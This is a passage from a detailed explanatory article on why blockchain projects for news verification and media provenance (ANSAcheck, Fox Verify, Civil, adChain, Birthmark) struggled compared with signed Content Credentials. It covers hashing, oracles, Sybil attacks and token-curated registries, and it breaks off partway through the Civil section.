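# Why decentralized ledgers for verifying truth and content provenance have struggled

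## What a shared ledger can and cannot prove

Decentralized verification is the attempt to establish whether a news report is true, whether a source deserves trust or where a photograph came from, without letting one company, publisher or government decide. Since about 2016, a series of projects have tried to do this with blockchains, which are records that many computers keep in identical copies. Most of these projects closed or stayed small. The most widely adopted approach, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to the media file and does not need a blockchain.

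Both approaches use the same few cryptographic techniques, which are older than Bitcoin. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to 1991, when a signed chain of records served as a ledger for digital documents and made it easy to show that none of them had changed.

### The cryptographic parts

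A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from one character to a feature film, into 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, while the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Changing a single pixel in a photo also produces a hash with no visible relation to the original. Nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair would require about 2^128 attempts, which Yaga and colleagues estimate would take the whole Bitcoin network of 2015 some 36 trillion years.

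A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. If a newsroom signs the hash of a photo, any reader with the newsroom's public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the photo has changed or someone signed with a different key. Anyone who steals the private key can make signatures that pass the same check.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. A newsroom with four photos, A to D, would hash each photo, then hash A's and B's hashes together, do the same with C's and D's, and hash the two results into a single root. To prove that photo C belongs to the set, the newsroom provides only D's hash and the combined hash of A and B, which anyone with photo C can use to recompute the root. For a million photos, the proof needs about twenty hashes.

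A ledger is an append-only record kept in many copies, and a blockchain is a ledger whose keepers agree on new entries by a consensus rule. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous block's header. If someone changes an entry in block 100, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 101, so block 101 and every later block become invalid. Under proof of work, Bitcoin's consensus rule, whoever first solves a guessing puzzle gets to add the next block. Yaga and colleagues give a simplified example in which a computer must find a number that, written after the word "blockchain", produces a hash with six leading zeros. Their computer needed 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds, while checking the answer takes one hash. Proof of stake has no such puzzle and instead favors participants in proportion to the cryptocurrency they have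 locked up.

All this makes old entries hard to rewrite, but not impossible. An attacker with more than half of the computing power behind a proof-of-work chain can add blocks faster than everyone else and replace recent entries. A chain is even more vulnerable once most of the people maintaining it have left. Yaga and colleagues warn against using such a chain as a historical record, since an attacker could easily overpower the few who remain. This is a problem for a small project that runs its own chain as an archive of evidence.

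A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The keepers run it and must all get the same result. For example, a smart contract could hold a deposit and pay it out once it has signatures from two named keys. A token is a unit of account or ownership on such a ledger. NIST's *Blockchain Networks* distinguishes interchangeable tokens, which work like coins and often carry voting rights, from tokens with a unique identifier, each of which stands for one particular thing, such as a photo.

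### Four questions about one photograph

Suppose a news agency's photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in Porto on the morning of 3 March. The agency signs the hash of the file and writes hash and signature to a blockchain at noon, a step that goes by the name of anchoring. In June a stranger posts the picture with the caption "Lisbon this morning, after the water company opened the dam without warning". A reader might want to know four things:

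- Is this file unaltered since a given time?
- Who issued it?
- Does it show what the caption says it shows?
- Is the claim about the water company true?

A shared ledger works well for detecting alteration. If a photograph's hash was recorded at noon on 3 March, a reader can hash their copy and look for the result on the chain. A match proves that exactly these bytes existed by then, but not that the photographer took the picture that day. The file could already have been ten years old, or an image generator could have made it. A missing match proves even less, because a platform that shrinks or recompresses the picture changes its hash, so an honest copy fails the check. The check also doesn't cover the caption, so the original file passes even if its caption is false.

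The second question, who issued the file, requires information from outside the chain. The signature shows which key signed the file, but not whose key it is. Yaga and colleagues point out that a blockchain links entries to the holders of private keys but has no means of linking those holders to real people. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a review of blockchain proposals in accounting, similarly notes that an auditor can trace data to a signature, but not necessarily to a person who takes responsibility for it.

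An entry on a shared ledger can be permanent with little evidence behind it. The start-up Verisart offered to record works of art on Bitcoin's blockchain so that dealers could trust their history. *How I became Leonardo da Vinci on the Blockchain* (Eden, 2018) describes how Eden permanently registered himself as the painter of the Mona Lisa by sending the company an email address and a photo of the painting from Wikipedia. The fault was arguably in Verisart's identity check rather than the blockchain, but the record's reliability depended on that check, which took place off the chain.

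A university diploma is the opposite case. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, uses the example of academic records that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) puts on Bitcoin's blockchain. Anyone can upload a forged MIT diploma there, but only MIT can sign it with MIT's private key, so an employer who has MIT's public key will spot the forgery at once. This works because the employer already knows and trusts MIT.

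The ledger can disprove the caption's "this morning" if the reader can match the posted copy to the original, because a file anchored in March cannot show a flood in June. It cannot confirm that the photograph was taken in Porto or rule out Lisbon. Somebody has to check the location by comparing the shop fronts with street photographs or phoning the photographer. Hashes and signatures also cannot establish whether the water company opened the dam without warning.

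The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which promotes signed media and publishes the standard behind Content Credentials, concedes in its own explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, also promotes signed media, and its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) gives publishers the same answer.

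Early blockchain proposals were less careful. *Using Blockchain to Rein in The New Post-Truth World* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which publishers enroll, sign their stories and put them into a Merkle tree on a shared chain. A reader then runs a check called "proof-of-truthfulness". The check establishes only that the story is in the tree, so a false story from an enrolled publisher would pass. A publisher that spreads fake news loses reputation and eventually its place in the system, but this penalty presupposes that someone has already worked out which news is fake. The publishers' identities also come from outside the system, from an existing list of public keys.

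### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers ran into the general form of this problem early. In 2011 Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, observed that its nodes "cannot measure arbitrary conditions" and would have to rely on what he called an oracle. The oracle problem is that a ledger has no direct access to events in the outside world, so someone must report them, and that person must either be trustworthy or have a reason to tell the truth.

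One technical problem is that a smart contract cannot look up a fact itself. All the computers that run the contract must reach the same result, and a web page may return different things from one second to the next. A person or program therefore has to submit the fact as data. Caldarelli traces successive attempts to make that submission safe. Oraclize, an early service, fetched data from a source and attached cryptographic proof that nobody had altered it on the way, but the proof did not show whether the source was right. Orisi asked several reporters instead of one, but anonymous reporters can collude, or turn out to be one person. Truthcoin, proposed in 2014, was designed to make lying unprofitable through rewards and penalties, and was still in development eleven years later. Caldarelli concludes that the difficulty is "epistemological", because a blockchain can guarantee the integrity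 of data once it is recorded, but not that the data was true when it arrived.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that blockchain lending and trading services lost over $400 million in 2022 to 41 attacks that manipulated oracles. It also cites a count of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications, of which only 15% considered oracles. Prices are easier to handle than news because a service can average them over time to reduce the effect of an outlier. Even so, Caldarelli notes that an outlying value is not necessarily wrong. That objection is much stronger for news, where the one report that disagrees with all the others is sometimes correct.

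A newspaper's own database also has this weakness. Yaga and colleagues say that faulty sensors and lying humans are a problem for digital systems in general, and that blockchains worsen the problem mainly where participants are pseudonymous. But a newspaper can correct its database and be held responsible for the error in court. On a blockchain, the false entry stays, and at best a later entry contradicts it.

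### The Sybil attack

Counting many people's answers protects against a single untrustworthy reporter only if nobody can vote more than once. In a Sybil attack, someone gains influence by posing as many separate participants. If sixty readers vote on whether the Porto photo is genuine and one fraudster opens a hundred accounts, the fraudster wins. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralized authority, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. His remedy was a trusted agency that certifies identities, the kind of institution that decentralized projects hoped to do without.

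Blockchains do without the agency by tying influence to hardware or money. A thousand fake identities are useless without computing hardware under proof of work, or without money under proof of stake. This works well for a payment ledger, since the participants only have to agree on which valid entries come next. Token-weighted voting, in which influence is proportional to the tokens a participant holds or stakes, applies the same defense to questions of fact. It stops a fraudster from gaining influence through a hundred empty accounts, but it still gives a rich person with one account more influence, even though holding more tokens does not make anyone a better judge of a flood.

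### Three designs

If the employer in Caldarelli's diploma example already trusts MIT's key, the blockchain adds only a date that MIT cannot later change and a copy that MIT cannot quietly delete. Whether these are worth the trouble depends on whom the users distrust, and different answers have led to three designs.

Open blockchains, such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, let anyone read the record, submit entries and compete to add blocks. They suit people who distrust every possible record-keeper, but users must accept fees, delays in recording entries, full public visibility and permanent errors. Because anyone can open an account without identification, open blockchains also start with the least information about who issued what.

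In a ledger run by a consortium, a group of organizations decides who may add blocks and can expel members who misbehave. Such ledgers are faster, and the members know each other. The EU-funded Content Personalisation Network, a marketplace project whose partners included the broadcasters Deutsche Welle and VRT, chose one for its licensing contracts. In *What use is blockchain for journalism?*, a technologist on the project told Erkkilä that Ethereum gave them no control over who validated their transactions. But the members of a consortium can also agree to replace any number of past blocks, so outsiders have to trust the group. Caldarelli doubts that such a ledger retains much advantage. He argues that parties who must rely on intermediaries anyway end up with a slow and overpriced version of ordinary software, and he cites the shipping company Maersk as one of the firms now abandoning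 large projects.

Signed metadata with a trust list needs no shared ledger. In Content Credentials, the camera or editing program writes statements about the file into a block of data called a manifest, adds a hash of the content and signs the whole. A checking program verifies the signature and then looks for the signer's certificate authority, the organization that vouches for the signer's key, on a published list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page describes two such lists, a main one for authorities that certify signing products and another for time-stamping authorities. A time-stamping authority signs a hash together with the current time, which dates the content as an anchor would, but users must trust the authority instead of the blockchain. Any organization that runs a certificate authority and meets the published requirements can join the main list, according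 to C2PA (2025). C2PA is still a gatekeeper, because it writes the requirements and keeps the list. It says it left blockchains out to avoid their complexity, environmental impact and problems of scale.

### From blockchain news to signed media

Qayyum and colleagues trace the alarm about fake news to two election results in 2016. Proposals to fix it with blockchains followed over the next three years. Civil, a New York start-up, wanted token holders to govern a network of newsrooms. Forbes tested writing its articles' metadata to a blockchain through Civil's software. Nwzer, in the Netherlands, planned to record its contributors' reputations on Ethereum. Erkkilä, an editor at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, surveyed these efforts from the London School of Economics in late 2018 and found that use in working systems was "close to non-existent". He also noticed that newsrooms could do everything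 the start-ups proposed without a blockchain, including publishing an article's editing history. By mid-2020, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk had reported that Civil and TruStory had closed. TruStory, a debate site where users staked tokens on their claims, had struggled to reach 1,000 active users.

The turn to signed metadata began while these projects were still running. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology, and C2PA now writes the standard that the initiative's tools implement. By July 2026, IPTC counted more than 400 C2PA member organizations besides those on its steering committee, which includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. A few groups combine signed metadata with blockchains. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* mentions Starling Lab, which uses a blockchain for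 distributed storage, and Numbers Protocol, which stores Content Credentials on its own blockchain.

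## Recording media files on a blockchain

Projects that record media on a blockchain rarely store the media there, because space on a public chain is expensive. They keep the photos or articles on ordinary servers, hash each file, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and write the tree's root to the chain. Anyone can later check a file against that root.

### Anchoring four files

Suppose the agency in Porto has four files from the flood: a photo of the street, a photo of the bridge, a video of the dam and a recorded interview. The table shows how the software would combine them, using invented hashes shortened to four characters.

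| What the program hashes | Result |
|---|---|
| Street photo | 3fa1 |
| Bridge photo | 90c4 |
| Dam video | 7be2 |
| Interview | d518 |
| 3fa1 followed by 90c4 | 52de |
| 7be2 followed by d518 | c07b |
| 52de followed by c07b | e964 (the root) |

The agency writes only e964 to the blockchain, in a single transaction, and keeps a short proof for each file. The dam video's proof consists of d518, 52de and the location of the block that holds the root. Three years later, a court expert hashes the video and gets 7be2. She appends d518 and hashes the result to get c07b, then puts 52de in front and hashes again to get e964. The block containing e964 dates from 3 March, so the video existed by then. She doesn't need the other three files or the agency's help.

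Suppose an editor resaves the bridge photo at slightly lower quality. It looks the same, but its hash is now 1c6f, and the calculation ends in b7d2 instead of e964. The expert cannot tell from the mismatch whether the editor recompressed the picture or painted out a person. The other three files still pass, because the street photo's proof contains the bridge photo's original hash and the other two proofs contain 52de. The agency can anchor the new version too, but only with a new date.

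### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Social media platforms routinely recompress photos, so an exact hash fails where readers most need it. A perceptual hash avoids this problem by encoding roughly what a picture looks like. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of gray pixels, nine wide and eight high, and records which pixel is brighter in each pair of horizontal neighbors, which gives 64 bits. Recompressing the bridge photo might flip two or three of them, while an unrelated photo would differ in about 32. The checking program could then accept a match with any registered photo that differs by at most, say, ten bits.

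Perceptual hashes can produce false matches. If the hash bits of unrelated photos were random, two hashes would differ by ten bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, which is about ten false matches per search in a registry of a billion photos. Real photos produce more false matches because many of them have a bright sky above dark ground. A forger can also adjust an image until its hash matches a registered one. And because the hash ignores small changes, it may miss an edit that matters, such as a different street sign. Readers therefore still have to compare a photo with any registered photo it matches.

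Perceptual hashes also work poorly with Merkle trees. A Merkle root can confirm an exact hash but can't help find similar ones, so someone has to run a searchable database of all the registered hashes. The New York Times explored perceptual hashing for its blockchain prototype and found that it needed refinement, according to CoinGeek's *New York Times blockchain has a long way to go*.

### A free timestamping service

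OpenTimestamps, the simplest anchoring service, is one of the few that clearly still work. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released it as a public test version in 2016. A user's computer hashes the file and sends only the hash to a server. The server combines all the hashes it receives within one second into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a "calendar" server, whose operator promises to record it in Bitcoin's blockchain within a reasonable time, usually a few hours. The user depends on the calendar server until then, but can afterwards download the complete proof and check it against their own copy of the blockchain.

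The service is free because any number of files can share one transaction. Todd argues that users need to place little trust in the servers, since the worst a combining server can do is go offline. It cannot fake a date, because the date comes from Bitcoin. The dates are approximate, and Todd puts the error in a Bitcoin block's time at two or three hours in most cases and almost certainly less than a day.

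Todd used OpenTimestamps to timestamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. Dozens of companies use the system, according to a talk at SFSCON (2025), an Italian free-software conference.

### What newsrooms built

Po.et tried to build a business around the same step. It launched in September 2017 and, according to Digital Content Next, raised $10 million by selling tokens to people who wanted a decentralized marketplace for content. Its chief executive, Jarrod Dicker, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a writer would be able to click a button in a publishing tool such as WordPress and get a timestamped record of the piece. But OpenTimestamps already offered timestamps for free, so Po.et's value depended on buyers coming to the marketplace. Dicker left for The Washington Post in January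 2019, after less than a year in the job (The Block, *Po.et CEO steps down to return to the Washington Post*, 2019). It is unclear whether Po.et ever formally closed.

The New York Times started by asking what readers wanted. Its News Provenance Project, which began in July 2019, worked with IBM on a blockchain record of how each news photo was captured, edited and published. Nieman Lab's *Here's how The New York Times tested blockchain* (2020) describes 34 interviews in three rounds: 15 people talked about how they judge news photos, seven tried several prototypes and 12 tried one final design. The prototype imitated a social media feed. In one example, a user shares a photo of a fire as if the fire were happening now, and the label under the photo shows that it is seven years old.

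Participants in these small qualitative studies tended to accept almost any image at first glance, and when they were skeptical, it was usually because of the slant of the caption or headline. A checkmark did not convince them. Several photos of the same event reassured them more than one photo's edit history, and they cared more about other headlines and links on the story than about how publishers had used a photo. The findings suggest that even a perfect blockchain record would have given readers information that few of them were looking for.

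The project also never tested whether rival organizations would maintain a shared ledger. The other news organizations and platforms on its network were theoretical, according to Ledger Insights' *New York Times explores blockchain for photo, news provenance*. Forkast's *Can blockchain protect journalism and push back against censorship?* reports that the Times concluded a real system would have to be affordable for publishers with far fewer resources. The prototype remained an experiment, and by early 2020 the team was also working with Adobe and Twitter on the Content Authenticity Initiative.

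ANSA, Italy's leading news agency, put a system into daily use. In spring 2020, false stories about Covid-19 were circulating under ANSA's name and logo, including one about the country's first death. ANSA launched ANSAcheck that April with the consulting firm EY. *Authenticating real news with ANSAcheck* (Lacity and Conway, 2020) describes how the system hashed each story and wrote the hashes to Ethereum in batches every 15 to 30 minutes, covering about 3,000 stories a day. A sticker under each story on ANSA's website linked to its record. When ANSA updated a story, the system added a new entry linked to the old one. EY managed the keys and fees, and the software postponed new entries when Ethereum became too expensive.

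ANSA's chief executive, Stefano De Alessandri, said the sticker confirmed a story's source, not its accuracy. He also told Lacity and Conway that "if it doesn't have an ANSAcheck tag, we didn't publish it", but that was too strong. In the first phase, the stickers appeared only on ANSA's own website, while 90% of the agency's business was supplying other media. A genuine ANSA story in a newspaper, or a screenshot of one on Facebook, could easily lack the tag. Even on the website, readers who used automatic translation didn't see the individual stickers.

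ANSAcheck also used a weak hash function, MD5, for which researchers have long been able to construct two different inputs with the same hash. This doesn't let an outsider forge a match for a story that ANSA has already published, but someone who controls the text before publication could prepare two versions with the same hash and swap them later. A public blockchain mainly adds protection against changes by the publisher itself, and MD5 weakens that protection.

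Accounts conflict on whether ANSAcheck still works. EY's *How an Italian news agency used blockchain to combat fake news*, an undated case study from 2024 or later in which the vendor describes its own product, says that it does, and that it helped readers recognize cloned versions of ANSA's website early in the war in Ukraine. A critic's website, ANSIACheck, says that it does not. The critic built a substitute using SHA-256 and OpenTimestamps, in three hours according to the site, and it was registering ANSA stories in November 2025. The substitute suggests that the anchoring itself took little money or effort.

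Fox Corporation's system, Verify, did not always recognize Fox's own stories. Verify signed each item and recorded it on Polygon, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum, so that readers could confirm that a story came from Fox. Fox began a closed test in August 2023, during the first Republican presidential debate, and had registered 89,000 items by the public launch in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Fox and Polygon Labs’ Verify Becomes the Latest Deepfake Solution*. NewscastStudio's *Fox launches Verify* (2024) tested the tool on several stories. It verified a recap of the 2022 midterm elections and a story about college football, but not a story about Fox's settlement with the voting-machine company Dominion, although that story came from the same publishing system and was newer than the election recap.

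Fox may not have registered that story, its text may have changed, or the tool may have had a bug. A reader can't tell which, and the failure is awkward because the story was about Fox's own legal trouble. The Block's *Fox Corporation onboards TIME as first publishing partner on Polygon-based Verify Protocol* reported that TIME joined later in 2024 as the first outside publisher and that Fox planned to move Verify to a dedicated blockchain. It is unclear whether Verify is still in active use.

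### Registering someone else's work

The critic's copy of ANSAcheck also shows how open these registries are. Its owner needed no permission to anchor ANSA's headlines, and in December 2025 the site was registering BBC stories as well. The timestamps are valid, but they don't prove who wrote the articles. The site hashes the headline, summary, date and web address together, so one headline about Ukraine's deficit received three different hashes because ANSA had posted the story at three addresses a few seconds apart.

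The earliest entry on the chain doesn't prove authorship either. If the Porto photographer posts the picture online at ten and the agency doesn't anchor the original until noon, a stranger can anchor a copy at eleven and have the earlier entry. Todd points out that a timestamp shows a chat log existed last year, but someone could have timestamped two conflicting logs and revealed only the convenient one. A forger could likewise anchor five copies of the flood photo, each with a different caption, and wait to see which becomes useful.

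A wrong entry is also permanent. ANSA's linked updates are a reasonable way to handle this for news, where readers may want to see that a correction took place, but they do less to protect trust in the label itself. People in the Times interviews were likely to stop trusting a provenance label once it had appeared on a false report, which can happen when a newsroom publishes breaking news quickly.

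For many of these purposes, a signed timestamp from a time-stamping authority would do the same job within seconds, with no wait for a block. It could help ANSA show in a lawsuit what it had published on a given day, which is one of the uses EY now advertises for the blockchain version. Comandini (2018) points out in a thesis on timestamping that the authority may maliciously set a wrong date. That risk seems remote in an ordinary dispute over a news story, but a user can guard against it by obtaining both a signed and a blockchain timestamp. OpenTimestamps' proof format allows for several independent notaries, including authorities that issue conventional signed timestamps.

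### Archives that somebody wants to change

Independent anchoring is more useful when the people who hold a file, or someone who can break into their servers, have a reason to alter it. Todd gives the example of a break-in at the cage that holds a company's servers in a shared data center, a week after the company's last off-site backup. If the company had timestamped its records, auditors could show which ones existed before the break-in and concentrate on the rest. Similarly, the Internet Archive's staff could alter a stored web page, but with the timestamps in Bitcoin they could no longer do so unnoticed.

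The strongest case for recording media files on a blockchain is war-crimes evidence. A group may hold videos of an airstrike for ten years before a trial. A government may hack the group or pressure a time-stamping authority in its territory, and the defense may accuse the group of doctoring the videos. If the group anchored each video on a blockchain the day it arrived, the defense would have to argue that someone forged it by then, before anyone knew which details would matter in court. Forkast reported that Hala Systems, a company that monitored the war in Syria, recorded events there on a public ledger called Hedera Hashgraph for similar reasons.

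If a file is anchored only when it reaches the archive, someone could alter it after it leaves the camera and before it arrives. Starling Lab, a Stanford research group that works on preserving digital evidence, tried to address this in a pilot with Reuters and Canon. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes a workflow that kept a photo's provenance data intact from the camera through the newsroom's content management system. The pilot, which has ended, needed modified prototype cameras.

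Numbers Protocol has its own blockchain, so the dates in its records are only as reliable as the computers that maintain that chain. An archive meant to last for decades is safer using a chain that many unrelated people have reasons to keep running, or using several notaries at once.

### Birthmark, a ledger for camera records

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes storing camera records on a consortium ledger, because Content Credentials travel inside the image file and are lost when a platform strips its metadata. Press-freedom groups, fact-checking networks and similar organizations would run the ledger, which would have no token.

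When a photographer takes a picture, the camera hashes the pixels and encrypts a fingerprint of its sensor, which the manufacturer measured at the factory. It sends both to two independent servers. Each server forwards the encrypted fingerprint, but not the hash, to the manufacturer, which confirms that the fingerprint belongs to a genuine camera. The ledger accepts the record if both servers and the manufacturer have signed it. This keeps the photo's identity from the manufacturer and the camera's identity from the servers, which would be valuable to a photographer working under a hostile government.

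The running costs look modest. Each record takes 153 bytes, so a million photos a day would add about 56 gigabytes a year. Ryan estimates $100 to $150 a month to run one copy of the ledger, plus about $2 of extra hardware per camera. At five billion photos a day, Ryan's figure for worldwide use, the ledger would grow by roughly 280 terabytes a year, a much larger commitment for a nonprofit.

A blockchain record does have an advantage over removable metadata, but a smaller one than Ryan suggests. A reader could look up a photo whose metadata is gone, but only if every pixel is unchanged. Ryan says that verification survives compression and social media processing, but the lookup key is an exact SHA-256 hash of the pixels. Lossy recompression changes pixels, so the lookup should fail for the same reason it did for the bridge photo. A perceptual hash would still match after small changes, but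 it would bring back false matches. Ryan also suggests that platforms could register each altered copy and link it to the original, but the system would then depend on the platforms' cooperation again.

Even when an image's pixels match the record, the recorded place and owner would be hard to check if a platform had stripped the image's metadata. The ledger stores both only in scrambled form, and the metadata holds the random values needed to check them. Birthmark also accepts staged scenes, as Ryan acknowledges, and would presumably accept photos of a screen.

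As of February 2026, Birthmark was a specification and a prototype built from a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Ryan considers the remaining challenges organizational, above all forming the coalition that would run the ledger. That coalition did not yet exist. The project would also need either camera makers to take part or enough people to install a phone app.

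## Token votes on which publishers to trust

A record of who published a story is useful only to readers who already know which publishers deserve trust. Somebody has to list those publishers, which gives them power over any publisher that wants to be included. In 2017 Mike Goldin proposed giving the job to a market. His *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* describes a token-curated registry as a list that token holders control through deposits, challenges and token-weighted votes. The news start-up Civil made the best-known attempt to apply the idea to journalism.

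### One challenge, step by step

In Goldin's design, readers use the list for free, candidates want to be on it, and token holders decide which candidates are listed. Suppose such a registry lists trustworthy Portuguese news sites, and a new site, the Douro Courier, wants to join. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The Courier applies by locking up a deposit of 1,200 of the registry's tokens. If nobody objects within a week, it joins the list. It can withdraw the deposit if it later leaves.
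2. A token holder who thinks the Courier invents its sources challenges the application by staking another 1,200 tokens.
3. Token holders vote, and each token counts as one vote. They first submit only a hash of their vote combined with a secret number, and reveal both after voting closes. This way nobody can wait to see which side is winning.
4. The smart contract takes the loser's 1,200 tokens. Half go to the winner of the challenge and half to the voters on the winning side, in proportion to their tokens. Voters on the losing side gain and lose nothing.

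Token holders can challenge an already listed site in the same way. The table shows what everyone gains or loses, depending on whether Ana, the largest holder, takes part.

| | Ana votes to reject | Ana does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for admitting | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tokens for rejecting | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Douro Courier | −1,200 | +600 |
| Challenger | +600 | −1,200 |
| Ana (4,000 tokens) | +480 | 0 |
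| Bruno (1,000 tokens, rejects) | +120 | 0 |
| Carla, Duarte and Eva (1,000 tokens each, admit) | 0 | +200 each |

Three of the five voters want to admit the Courier, but Ana's tokens outweigh theirs. The challenger stands to win 600 tokens or lose 1,200, so a challenge pays only if the chance of winning the vote is above two in three. That chance may differ a lot from the chance that the Courier invents its sources.

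### Why voters might be careful, and why they might not

Goldin argues that the token's price gives its holders a reason to keep the list good. If the list is good, readers use it, so publishers want to be on it and have to buy tokens for their deposits. This raises the price and makes the token holders richer. They could make a quick profit by rejecting every candidate and sharing the deposits, but nobody would apply to an empty list, and their tokens would become worthless. This is also why Goldin wants each registry to have its own token. One badly kept list wouldn't affect the price of Bitcoin, so voters paid in Bitcoin would have no reason to protect the list.

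But each voter gets only a small part of this benefit. Suppose the registry has a million tokens worth ten cents each, and one correct decision raises their combined value by 1%, or $1,000. Carla, who holds 1,000 tokens, gains $1 from it. If she votes with the majority, she gets 200 tokens, worth $20. She therefore gains twenty times as much from agreeing with the majority as from a correct decision, and she gets the 200 tokens even if the majority is wrong.

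Goldin saw part of this problem. Since a wrong vote costs nothing, he thought some voters might flip a coin instead of studying the candidate, or always vote the same way. He considered the latter worse, because a few careful voters can decide the outcome when the others split at random, but not when the others vote as a bloc.

The economist Alex Tabarrok worked out when checking a candidate pays, in *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* (2018). Suppose a check costs C and gives the right answer with probability p, and that the voters who check all vote according to what they find. A voter who checks ends up on the winning side with probability p, and one who flips a coin with probability ½. The prize is half the stake, divided among N voters, so checking pays if

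(p − ½) × (½ × stake) / N > C.

If a check is 90% accurate, the stake has to be at least five times the cost of the check before even one voter will do it. If properly checking the Courier's ownership and sources takes a day and costs $300, the stake would have to be $1,500 for one voter and $7,500 for five. The Courier's 1,200 tokens are worth $120. Higher deposits would solve this, but they would also keep out small newsrooms. Tabarrok adds that voting is wasteful even when it works, because every voter repeats a check that a trusted source could do once.

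His calculation also assumes that voters expect each other to vote for the truth. Truth is one possible Schelling point, an answer that people choose without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it. A shared prejudice can be another, and so can the vote that a large token holder announces in advance.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Token Curated Registries*, showed that this problem remains even if everyone knows exactly how good the candidate is. They modeled a later version of Goldin's design, in which voters on the losing side forfeit part of their tokens. Say the penalty is 10% and everyone except Carla votes to reject an excellent site. If she votes to admit it, she loses 100 tokens, but if she votes with the others, she gets a share of the winnings. She also does better by voting with the others if they all vote to admit a terrible site. With more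 than two voters, a unanimous vote either way is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no voter can gain by switching alone, while a split vote never is.

All voters would be better off admitting the excellent site, because their tokens would gain value. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest this might draw them toward the right answer, but say there is no guarantee. The proof treats the result as fixed when one voter switches, so it doesn't cover someone like Ana, who can decide a vote alone. The proof also holds without the penalty. If losing voters keep their tokens, as in Goldin's first version, joining the majority still pays better than opposing it.

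In their model, a token holder might also have reason to challenge a good site. If the Courier's challenger holds 6,000 tokens, a win adds 10% to that holding. The challenger may therefore do better by getting the Courier rejected, unless admitting it would raise the token's price by more than 10%.

Many token holders may not vote at all. Wang and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism*, proposed giving new tokens to everyone who votes, so that non-voters' share of the total shrinks. They simulated 100 voters deciding on 50 items. When nine in ten voters were well informed, the list improved with nearly every vote. When only one in ten was, the list was worthless with or without the extra tokens. The second result partly reflects their assumption that uninformed voters are wrong 85% of the time, much worse than a coin flip.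 Still, the scheme rewards people for voting whether or not they are informed. When the reward was raised from 2% to 5% per vote, uninformed people who frequently voted ended up richer than informed people who seldom did.

Tsoukalas and Falk (2018) found in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* that weighting votes by tokens generally discourages truthful voting and makes the result less accurate, unless users are strategic enough to work out how the platform combines their votes. Accuracy also falls as truthful voters' token holdings become more unequal.

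### adChain

The first registry of this kind on the public Ethereum blockchain was for advertisers, according to MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites*. Advertisers lose money to fake sites with fake visitors, so in 2018 the company MetaX launched the adChain Registry, where token holders voted on which sites were genuine. This should have been an easy case, because judging whether a website belongs to a real publisher is much simpler than judging whether its journalism is trustworthy.

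The voters nevertheless rejected Facebook and The New York Times. Tabarrok's explanation is that they correctly guessed most other voters disliked both, though he gives no evidence of their motives. One could argue that Facebook isn't a publisher, but it is hard to see how a voter who had checked could have doubted that the Times was a real newspaper.

According to Blockcast, by about the end of 2019 MetaX had turned to auditing tools that relied less on blockchain, and its website no longer mentioned blockchain. It is unclear how much the registry's own decisions contributed to this change. Advertisers could also get lists elsewhere, and Jain and Applebaum (2018) had predicted in *Token Curated Registries* that most such registries would lose to centralized ones. They worked for Multicoin Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to the idea.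 They argued that people judge a list largely by its publisher's reputation, and that token votes can work only for facts that are public, objective and easy to verify.

### Civil's constitution and its court

Matthew Iles, a former marketing executive, first proposed Civil in November 2016 as a new kind of social media company, according to MEDLab's short history of the project, *Civil*. By October 2017, Civil had become a plan to make journalism sustainable, and ConsenSys, a company that develops and funds Ethereum projects, had committed $5 million. Iles's co-founder, Matt Coolidge, expected at least a thousand newsrooms on the platform by the end of 2018 (GIJN's *Can Civil’s Blockchain Save Journalism?*).

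To join, a newsroom signed the Civil Constitution, which set standards for ethical journalism, and deposited some of Civil's tokens, called CVL. The planned deposit was worth about a month's rent for a studio apartment in a big American city. The rest of the process closely followed Goldin's design. Civil's *4 Ways to Use CVL*, a document for token buyers, explains that a challenger had to name the standard the newsroom had broken and match its deposit, and that voters on the losing side kept their tokens.

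Civil's main addition was an appeals body, the Civil Council, made up of journalists, scholars and free-speech lawyers and led by Vivian Schiller, a former head of the US public broadcaster NPR. Anyone on the losing side of a vote could stake a deposit and appeal to the Council. If it overturned the vote, the tokens that had changed hands went back to their previous owners. Token holders could veto the Council's decision with a supermajority vote. Coolidge said the Council would step in if, for example, a newsroom led by the white nationalist Richard Spencer won a vote.

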